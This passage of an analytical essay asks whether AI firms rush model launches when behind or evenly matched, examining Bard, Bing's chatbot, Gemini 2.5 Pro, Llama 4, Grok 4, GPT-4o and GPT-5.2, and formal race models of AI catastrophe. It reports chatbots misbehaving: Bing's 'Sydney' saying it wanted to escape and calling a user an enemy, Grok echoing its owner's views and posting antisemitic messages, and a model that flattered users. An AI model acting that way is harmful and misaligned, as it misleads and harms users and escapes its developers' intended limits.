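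Google's launch of Bard doesn't clearly support the view that trailing firms rush. Google was behind in AI chatbots, since it had no public one and OpenAI had already trained a much stronger model, GPT-4. But Google also handled more than 90% of the world's web searches. It may have hurried because it was behind, or because it was an incumbent whose main business was under threat.

The timing doesn't show whether Google rushed because it was behind. Google's technical position was the same on 1 December 2022 as it had been a week earlier, but in between a rival had made a move that everyone could see. A rival's visible move was also the best predictor of Unsafe choices in the experiment. Google may have learned from ChatGPT that it was behind, but Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had followed OpenAI's earlier models, knew how good OpenAI's people were, and was surprised by how much users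 liked the product.

Most accounts of the alarm inside Google are about search. One executive told Grant and Metz that the response to chatbots was make or break for the company's future. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019 but returned for several meetings about AI strategy, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Investors were also nervous, and Alphabet's shares fell 12% between ChatGPT's release and the new year.

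Google had lost ground in its main business before without comparable alarm. The Economist's *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?* reported that Google's share of American spending on search advertising was on course to fall to 54%, from 67% in 2016, largely because of Amazon. According to the magazine, this caused less alarm because Amazon and the others took some of the advertising but never threatened the search engine's existence in the way a chatbot might.

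A later account is consistent with this. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), an employee of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, who had worked on training models said that Google had neglected agentic coding, in which an AI system writes software largely by itself, while it raced to defend search from ChatGPT. If so, being behind in coding did not make Google rush in the same way, perhaps because it had no comparable business to lose there. This is one person's account, and Google disputes the article's broader argument about morale.

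But the way Google treated its own products supports the other explanation. It opened Bard within about sixteen weeks of ChatGPT's release and kept it separate from the search engine. It did not present a version of search with AI-written answers until May, and then only as an experiment. Pichai gave the example of a parent looking up a child's dose of Tylenol, and said there was "no room to get that wrong". So Google took more risk with the product in which it was behind and had no users than with the one in which it led. The view that trailing firms rush predicts this, if a firm's position is judged separately for each product.

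Bard's launch therefore supports only the narrower claim that a firm rushes when it is behind in something that threatens its existing business. Being behind seems not to have been enough, since Google left LaMDA unreleased for more than a year without much concern about who else might be building a chatbot. The threat to search was probably needed, but we cannot tell from a single case whether a trailing firm with no business to protect would also have rushed.

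The threat also developed more slowly than the alarm implied. By July 2023 Google's share of web searches had risen slightly, to 93.1%, and Bing's was still 2.8%, according to Kahn. These figures leave out questions that people had begun asking chatbots instead, and in a survey that May 60% of Americans aged 16 to 34 said they preferred asking ChatGPT to searching on Google. Young people's habits were changing, but the change took years. Pichai has since said that without ChatGPT Google would probably have launched a few months later, and nothing in the early figures suggests that Google would have lost the search business by waiting that long.

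### Safety, accuracy or both

Accuracy was the most visible problem, and the telescope error is the clearest sign of haste, because a web search could have caught it before the announcement. Bard's tendency to invent facts is less clearly a sign of haste, because every language model did this, and Google had been holding LaMDA back since 2021 partly for that reason. In July 2023 Jack Krawczyk, a senior director on the Bard team, told Kahn that nobody yet had a reliable way to prevent it. Another three months of testing would have uncovered more errors and led to some fixes, but it would not have produced a chatbot that people could trust. Google launched Bard with a level of error that it had previously refused to accept.

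Bard's faults were a matter of safety as well as accuracy, since wrong advice about landing a plane or diving can kill someone who follows it. Reviewers objected in March that Bard could cause harm, and Google lowered its standard for fairness, which was a safety measure. It kept the full standard for child safety, so it was choosing which checks to relax. Google also warned its users. When Bard opened, Pichai said that "things will go wrong", according to Prakash (2023) in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*. The label "experiment" also served a commercial purpose. Employees said that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if it carried that name, according to Bloomberg's article in Insurance Journal.

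None of the workers' complaints concerned the dangers OpenAI's outside testers looked for in GPT-4, such as help with chemical weapons. Those dangers were probably smaller in Bard, because Google had deliberately used a small version of LaMDA. Pichai compared it to a souped-up Honda Civic racing against more powerful cars, and said he had not wanted to release a more capable model before Google was sure it could handle one. A small model is also cheaper to run, so caution may not have been the only reason. But little more than a week after the release, Pichai told Hard Fork that Google would soon move Bard to its more capable PaLM models, perhaps by the time the interview came out.

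## Later launches by firms that were behind: Bing's chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4

Bard is only one case, and Google's search business complicates it. Four other launches also came from firms that were behind. Microsoft was behind in search, and Google, Meta and xAI were behind in capability.

| Launch | Position before the launch | Sign of a rush | Evidence that a rival or a deadline caused it |
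|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Far behind in search, but using the leading model | An earlier test without approval, and a warning from OpenAI | A recording of a Microsoft vice president |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 5.6 months behind | No model card for 22 days | Google's public remarks about its pace |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | 13.4 months behind | Release on a Saturday, before outside services ran it properly | Unnamed sources and timing |
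| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.5 months behind | No system card for six weeks | Timing alone |

### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft had worried for years about being behind in AI. Confino (2024) reported in Fortune that its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI in 2019, saying he was "very, very worried" about rivals' progress. Microsoft invested in OpenAI that year, and by early 2023 it could build on GPT-4, which was about a year ahead of anything from Google.

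Microsoft had less than 3% of the search market. It told investors in February 2023 that each percentage point of search advertising it gained would be worth about $2 billion in revenue. It also had few search users to lose if the chatbot went wrong. The argument that a trailing firm has reason to gamble therefore fits Microsoft much better than Google.

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, and opened it to a limited group of users. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Neuron Makers' *Code Red*, Nadella said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that the chatbot ran partly on GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, five weeks after Bing's launch.

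In long conversations the chatbot's replies could become hostile or strange. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him, according to Fortune (2023). TweakTown reported that in other conversations the chatbot called a user an "enemy" and claimed that it was never wrong. These replies were disturbing, but they did not involve the dangerous abilities that OpenAI's red team had looked for in GPT-4.

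Microsoft explained the chatbot's behaviour about a week after the launch, in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. It said sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, saying the vast majority of people found their answer within five. A week later it had raised the daily limit to 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023).

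The limit required no retraining, so Microsoft could easily have introduced it before the launch. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023) states that experts had attacked the chatbot in many rounds of testing before the preview, and that other testers had looked for problems in ordinary use. Either the testers rarely held long conversations, or Microsoft knew about the problem and accepted it.

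Microsoft argued that laboratory testing could not replace public use. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," its vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that month, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The argument has some merit, since some users talked to the chatbot for two hours, which few paid testers would think of doing. But members of the public had already found the fault. According to Fortune, users in India appear to have had similar conversations months before Roose did, and one complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022.

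OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of basing a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Both firms had the model, and Microsoft, which was behind in its market, released it first. The comparison is useful but loose, because OpenAI already had a popular chatbot and was under less pressure to release GPT-4.

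The best evidence about motive is a recording from late 2022, described in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In it, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told Microsoft's ethics and society team that the pressure from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly was "very very high". The recording is as strong as internal documents as evidence, and it concerns Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in general, including Bing.

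Microsoft was also spending less on one part of its safety work. The same team shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023. According to Fortune, Microsoft replied that it had been adding responsible AI staff elsewhere in the company. Haste still seems a better explanation for the chatbot's behaviour than reduced spending, because Microsoft had the staff to test it and introduced a remedy within days.

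### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's processes in 2021. Several people have since alleged that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

Microsoft's account of the test has changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the allegation public in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald republished. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft has since confirmed that it did test GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing,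 report claims* (2026).

The evidence that the test lacked approval is weaker than the evidence that it took place. Kokotajlo said only that others had told him about the missing approval. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts, that contains the same allegation. So does a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which Madhyamam summarises. In that version, OpenAI had advised against the test, and a member of OpenAI's board heard about it only informally, after a board meeting. These accounts may share some sources, but together they make it likely that Microsoft skipped the review.

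Kokotajlo also said that the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Shaw answered that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the first release of GPT-4 technology, in early 2023. These accounts could both be true if the reviewers approved the February launch after Microsoft had bypassed them the year before. In that case, they had an unusually clear warning of what might go wrong.

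The Indian user complained about the chatbot a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If that version used GPT-4, Microsoft skipped the review before there was any popular chatbot to respond to. It may have been hurrying to challenge Google, or it may not have taken the review seriously. The second explanation is plausible because a review in 2022 would not necessarily have delayed a public launch that was still months away.

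### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days later. It was six pages long and did not mention Google's safety framework. Google added more detail on 28 April and published a full technical report on 17 June, twelve weeks after the release.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described three sets of promises that critics believed Google had broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities. That October, it joined a G7 code with a similar promise. In Seoul in May 2024, it agreed to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in its testing. Google did not tell Nolan and Kahn whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini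 2.5 Pro, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the best then available. It applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model took first place on the ECI. A firm that released a weaker model just as late would not have broken the promise, so comparing firms by their broken promises makes the successful ones look worse.

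Google said it had finished its tests before the release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. Despite the experimental label, Google opened the model to all Gemini app users on 29 March, saying it wanted to get the model to more people as soon as possible.

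No public evidence contradicts Google's statement that it did the tests, and nobody has linked a serious accident to the missing model card. But the delay kept outsiders from learning that the model had exceeded an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, which Google disclosed in its later documentation. The model had not reached the level Google considered dangerous, but Google thought a model released in the following months might reach it.

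Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, took the missing reports as proof that companies were releasing models too quickly. But a late report does not show that the tests were late too.

Doshi told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry, which gives some support to the charge of haste. But Google had also not published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier model that was already generally available. This suggests that documentation had become a low priority at Google, and that the March release was not an emergency exception. Google was behind when it decided to launch, and it hurried the release, but unlike Microsoft, which apparently cut a review in India, it shows no sign of having cut safety tests.

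### Llama 4

Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Companies rarely launch important products at a weekend. When asked why Meta had done so, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied, "That's when it was ready."

The Llama 4 models were open-weight, so Meta could not withdraw or repair copies that people had already downloaded. Microsoft, by contrast, was able to limit Bing's conversations ten days after its launch. Testing before release is therefore more important for an open-weight model. Meta published a model card on launch day, with a section on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but critics found its safety report short and lacking in detail, according to Nolan and Kahn.

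The dispute that followed was mainly about LMArena, a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a chess-style rating. Meta advertised second place for Maverick, but it had entered an unreleased version tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked about 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised to please voters.

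Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. It had mentioned an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, though readers could easily miss this. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on benchmark questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times after he left that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had fallen out with the company's new management, but he was a senior insider and spoke on the record.

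Haste is a poor explanation for Llama 4's leaderboard entry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch, so the company put considerable work into its ranking. A firm under pressure to look competitive may spend extra time on its leaderboard results while rushing other work.

Haste better explains the model's poor performance in its first days. Al-Dahle said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that outside services would need several days to get them running properly. He nearly admitted that Meta hurried the product, but his statement does not show that Meta shortened any safety test.

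The Information, a technology news site, reported just before the launch that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because it did badly at reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's success that January had added to the pressure on Meta. Meta apparently delayed the models to improve them, then released them while they were still weak because it could not wait any longer.

Meta was more than a year behind the best model, so saving a few weeks could hardly have let it catch up. But it risked losing outside developers who built products on Llama, because they could switch to DeepSeek's free models. Meta was much closer to the best open-weight models than to the best models overall, so its managers may have been thinking about competition among open-weight models.

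### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Musk had said in late June that the model would come out just after 4 July, but nobody has shown that xAI kept to this target in spite of a bad test result.

Researchers at two rival firms publicly criticized the launch of Grok 4. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless to launch the model with no documentation of safety tests, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, but anyone could check that xAI had not published the documentation.

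Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. xAI published no results at the time, so outsiders could not check his claim. On 20 August, 42 days after the launch, it released a model card that covered tests of the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry and described filters to block requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The card supports Hendrycks's statement that xAI did tests, but it does not show how thorough they were before the launch.

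On 8 July, the day before xAI released Grok 4, the company's chatbot account on X, Musk's social network, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's newest public model was then Grok 3, though people often connect the episode with Grok 4. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a change, active for 16 hours, to the instructions and code around the chatbot. It said the underlying language model was not the cause. The episode is evidence of poor checks at xAI, but not evidence that it rushed its testing of Grok 4.

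Grok 4 had faults of its own. When people asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said and adopted his view. When asked for its surname, it could find jokes about the scandal online and answer "Hitler". xAI acknowledged both problems on 15 July and changed the model's instructions. Users had found the first within days by asking simple questions, so modest testing would probably have revealed it.

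Too little investment in safety explains these gaps better than a hurry to launch does. xAI had not published a system card for Grok 3 in February either, and it had missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework, which it published only in August, on the same day as Grok 4's card. Because xAI's earlier practice was no better, Grok 4's poor documentation is not clear evidence of a rushed launch.

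A late safety document is not a reliable sign that a firm is behind. Google and xAI were almost equally far behind before their launches, and both published their cards late. But OpenAI had the highest-scoring released model that February when it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and it too published its system card weeks after the release.

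## The view that evenly matched firms rush: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the two launches of 5 February 2026

On this view, firms hurry most when they are nearly level, because a few weeks can then decide which of them has the better model on the market. The firm narrowly ahead hurries as much as the one just behind. A firm a year ahead can take those extra weeks and keep its lead, and a firm a year behind gains little by saving them.

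### How a small lead makes a race dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this argument into mathematical form. They had in mind a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, not a series of chatbot launches. Each team has a capability c, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

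score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's level of safety is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, which means that a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

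Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between the best and the second-best team Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake it. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must choose a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stops competing once (1 − e)s is at least as large as s − Δ, which is the same as saying that s is no larger than Δ/e. This gives the result in the paper:

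leader's safety = Δ/e if the gap is smaller than e, and 1 otherwise

With an enmity of 0.4 and a gap of 0.04, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.46. Winning that way would be worth about 0.46 to the second team, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. With a gap of 0.3, the leader can choose 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Once the gap reaches 0.4, the leader has no reason to take any risk.

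In this version of the model, the most capable team always wins, so the leader causes the disaster, under pressure from a rival close behind. A rushed launch by a firm one month ahead therefore supports this view rather than the view that leaders rush because they are ahead.

More rivals make the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowledge of capabilities can also raise the risk. With two teams, the chance is only 50% if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. They can't tell when a rival is close, so they have less reason to cut their precautions to the minimum.

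Bova and colleagues use the model to examine a remedy in which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, so that each firm has less to lose if a rival wins. Suppose the teams in the example pledge half their profits to causes that they value as much as a rival's success. By the formulas in the paper, enmity in effect falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The leader with a gap of 0.3 could then be completely safe, but the leader with a gap of 0.04 would raise its safety only from 10% to 16%. Complete safety in the close race would take a pledge of about 94%.

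The model fits ordinary launches only loosely. It has one prize and one winner, while OpenAI and Google have both kept selling their products after every launch. Losing one round is much less damaging than losing the whole race, which should make firms more careful than they are in the model. But a disaster in the model always ruins the team that caused it, whereas a firm that releases a faulty chatbot may get the publicity while its users suffer the harm, which should make firms less careful. Safety work also always slows a team down in the model, although a real firm can run some tests while it is still improving the product.

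### When level firms can hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about evenly matched firms. After Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, they asked when firms that care only about profit would do so voluntarily.

The model has two firms, which can each change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. If the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the gap grows. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

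Two level firms could hold back by developing only as fast as safety research advances. If both do, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its own product improves more slowly but so does its rival's. A firm that holds back alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow down. The main result depends on how the risk of disaster compares with these two amounts. Fudenberg and Koh measure that risk as the constant risk that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

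| Risk of disaster in this example | If each firm can see the other's progress | If progress stays hidden until release |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Firms race, and lasting restraint cannot hold | Restraint cannot hold |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or restraint can last | Restraint can last only if the hidden period is short enough |
| Above 1 | Restraint can last, but racing at all times cannot | Restraint can last however long the hidden period is |

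The last column uses a looser test of what can last, under which the firms could also race at any level of risk. Its middle row also assumes that the risk never rises above the upper line.

In the middle range, two evenly matched firms would both do better by holding back, but they may race anyway because each does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a risk of 0.9 and a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Measured against the leader's current profits, racing is worth 0.3448 to it, while slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore races, although the difference is only 1.5%.

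When the firms do hold back, the one behind still develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may slow down or stop to wait for it, as long as safety research isn't too far behind, and once the firms are level they hold back together. This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found, since here a trailing firm hurries and level firms can be careful.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can cheat by racing in secret. If rivals see a new model only when its developer releases it, the developer can build a lead before then that they can't remove by racing in response. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour putting outside evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 do this, but under Fudenberg and Koh's model the evaluators would make restraint easier only if rivals also learned what they found.

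The two papers reach different conclusions about information because the firms in their models can use it in different ways. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much safety they cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can punish a rival for speeding up.

The firms behind the launches of 2024 and 2025 probably thought a disaster big enough to end the industry's profits was very unlikely. If so, Fudenberg and Koh would also expect a race. But their model covers how fast firms develop AI, not how long they test it. A firm could train its next model at full speed and still give testers three months with it.

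### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, Google I/O. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then had similar ECI scores, so the launch meets the view's condition that the firms be evenly matched.

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, under which it tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers fitted the work into a single week, although employees complained. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

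A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper anonymously that a week had been enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". He said the team had told itself afterwards not to do it again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that the company would allow more time in future.

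The representative also described careful preparations. In April he had realised that time would be short and agreed a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that everyone could start as soon as the model arrived.

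The fallback plan partly answers the complaint about the party. OpenAI could set the date before it had the test results and, if they were bad, change the model and keep the date. But the plan would work only if the testers found the danger within the week and managers had time to understand it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time for its review.

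Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* that the teams had nine days, which may be the same period counted differently. One source said people worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked, but this time she said the date could not change. According to Kahn and colleagues, the tests were not entirely finished or verified by the launch, and OpenAI relied on a preliminary judgement that the model was safe.

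Their sources also said that OpenAI chose the date because it knew Google was about to announce new features and preview a model with similar abilities to GPT-4o. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google and prevent reports that Google was pulling ahead. This is close to the situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a firm cuts its precautions because it knows that a rival is near. OpenAI denied the account and said that its release dates depend only on its own safety and readiness processes. That is hard to reconcile with its representative's statement that he knew in April, before the team had the final model, that the timing would be tight.

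GPT-4o is therefore a well-supported case of rushed safety testing. An OpenAI representative confirmed the short testing period, and the promise of more time next time implies that the company would normally have allowed more. The evidence that Google caused the hurry is weaker, because it comes from several unnamed people and OpenAI disputes it.

Outside red teamers had had versions of GPT-4o for months before that week's tests, and employees had expected the model to pass. OpenAI also held back some of the model's abilities at launch to continue its safety work. Its voice feature was not due until the autumn because of further safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had hurried to show this feature on stage in May, but it did not rush the release, because it thought the feature needed more work.

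### What OpenAI found after the release

GPT-4o had scored "medium" in the tests for persuasion risk, the risk from its ability to change people's minds or get them to act. After the launch, according to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit and told colleagues that the risk might be "high". If the researcher was right, and the safeguards did not reduce the risk enough, OpenAI had broken its rule against releasing models rated above "medium".

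OpenAI replied that "medium" was correct and that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests' method. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is weak evidence about the risk of persuasion, because people talked into a false belief by a chatbot will rarely report it as an accident. Kahn and colleagues do not describe the tests in enough detail for a reader to judge which ratings were wrong.

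Either way, OpenAI was still settling the model's rating after releasing it. With a few more weeks, it could have repeated the test, found any flaw, and launched with a firmer rating. Nobody has linked the disputed rating to any harm, and it concerned the original GPT-4o, not the later update that made the model flatter its users.

GPT-4o would have been just as capable if OpenAI had launched it two weeks later, but Google would have had the headlines first. In the theoretical model, a team cuts its precautions to win the race, whereas OpenAI seems to have cut them to influence what people thought of the race. Those opinions probably matter most when no firm is clearly ahead.

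Kahn and colleagues report similar complaints about OpenAI's next important model, o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024. Some staff thought that o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough. According to one source, Altman overruled them because he wanted to show investors in a new funding round that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Weeks after the launch, the team that fine-tunes models for usefulness and safety was still doing work on o1 that it would normally finish before a launch. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee replied that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

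The reported pressure to launch o1 came from a funding round, not from a rival's launch date. Being level with competitors may have added to that pressure, because investors compare firms. But firms that are far ahead or far behind also have to raise money, so the o1 launch supports this view less strongly than the GPT-4o launch does.

### GPT-5.2 and the code red

Gemini 3 Pro was one of Altman's reasons for the code red of 1 December 2025. He was also worried about a decline in ChatGPT's traffic and a loss of consumers to Google, according to a TechCrunch article reposted as aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

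OpenAI had first planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought the date forward to the 9th because of pressure from competitors, according to a TechYes report that appears to be a copy of an article in The Verge. 9to5Mac credits the date to Tom Warren of The Verge. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* gives the same account and attributes the date to people close to OpenAI's plans, but it may rest on Warren's reporting. All three articles may therefore depend on one reporter's sources. The TechYes report adds that OpenAI's release dates often change because of development problems, a shortage of servers or a rival's announcement.

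If the report is right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most 20 days, and perhaps only a few, since a launch planned for "later in December" would have come by the 31st.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that GPT-5.2 was a direct response to Gemini 3. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes her as saying that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that OpenAI's executives said they had worked on the model for "many months" and were developing several releases at once. They also said selected business customers, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks.

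The customers' tests are good evidence that OpenAI did not put the model together in ten days. They go back to three weeks before the launch, on 20 November, which was before the code red and only days after Gemini 3 came out. But a firm can work on a model for many months and still bring its release forward by a fortnight, so neither the tests nor the long development shows whether OpenAI moved the date.

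Simo's statement about the code red may be compatible with the report. According to Goldman, Altman had already promised in the memo of 1 December to release a new reasoning model the following week. If that model was GPT-5.2, OpenAI had chosen the week by the time he declared the code red. In that case, the code red did not cause the early date, but competition with Google could have caused both. Simo's broader claim, that the model was not a response to Gemini 3 at all, is harder to reconcile with the report.

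According to the TechCrunch article, some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay the release so that there would be more time to improve the model. Their request concerned the model's quality, and neither it nor the reports about the date show that OpenAI shortened a safety test. The customers spent their several weeks testing how well the model worked, which is not evidence of thorough safety testing either.

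Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 was better on nearly every measure of safety, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident staff have followed its safety protocols. She was promoting the product and did not say how long the tests had lasted. On the day of the launch, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT's conversations with a troubled user had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Those conversations could not have involved GPT-5.2. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress.

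GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later. The shorter gap may not be a sign of haste, because customers' tests suggest that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 overlapped in development. GPT-5.2 is a possible case of a rushed product, based on unnamed sources, but there is no sign that OpenAI cut its safety testing.

The launch of GPT-5.2 moved OpenAI from slightly behind Google on the ECI to slightly ahead, and the chance of such a gain makes hurrying attractive to a level firm. Other measures were just as close. GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 62 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 60, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. A few weeks' delay would have left Google in front over the holidays, but it would hardly have decided which firm led a year later.

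### Two models on the same day

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. They scored 155.6 and 155.9 respectively on the ECI, a difference of about eight days of progress, so by this measure the two launches were very evenly matched.

The firms were less evenly matched when judged by the models already out, because OpenAI was level with Google but Anthropic was a trailing firm that caught up. The order in coding tools was different again. Nolan wrote in Fortune that OpenAI was trying to reclaim its lead in AI coding, and Kahn had reported in December that Anthropic had a larger share of business customers by some figures.

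OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on the day of the launch. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. To get that rating, a model has to do well on three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and longer attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8.

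OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was dangerous enough for the "high" category but put it there as a precaution. A firm that cared only about speed would have preferred the lower rating, since the higher one requires more safeguards. OpenAI said the cyber safeguards took an "intensive, months-long" effort, so it must have begun them well before it knew the results of the last tests.

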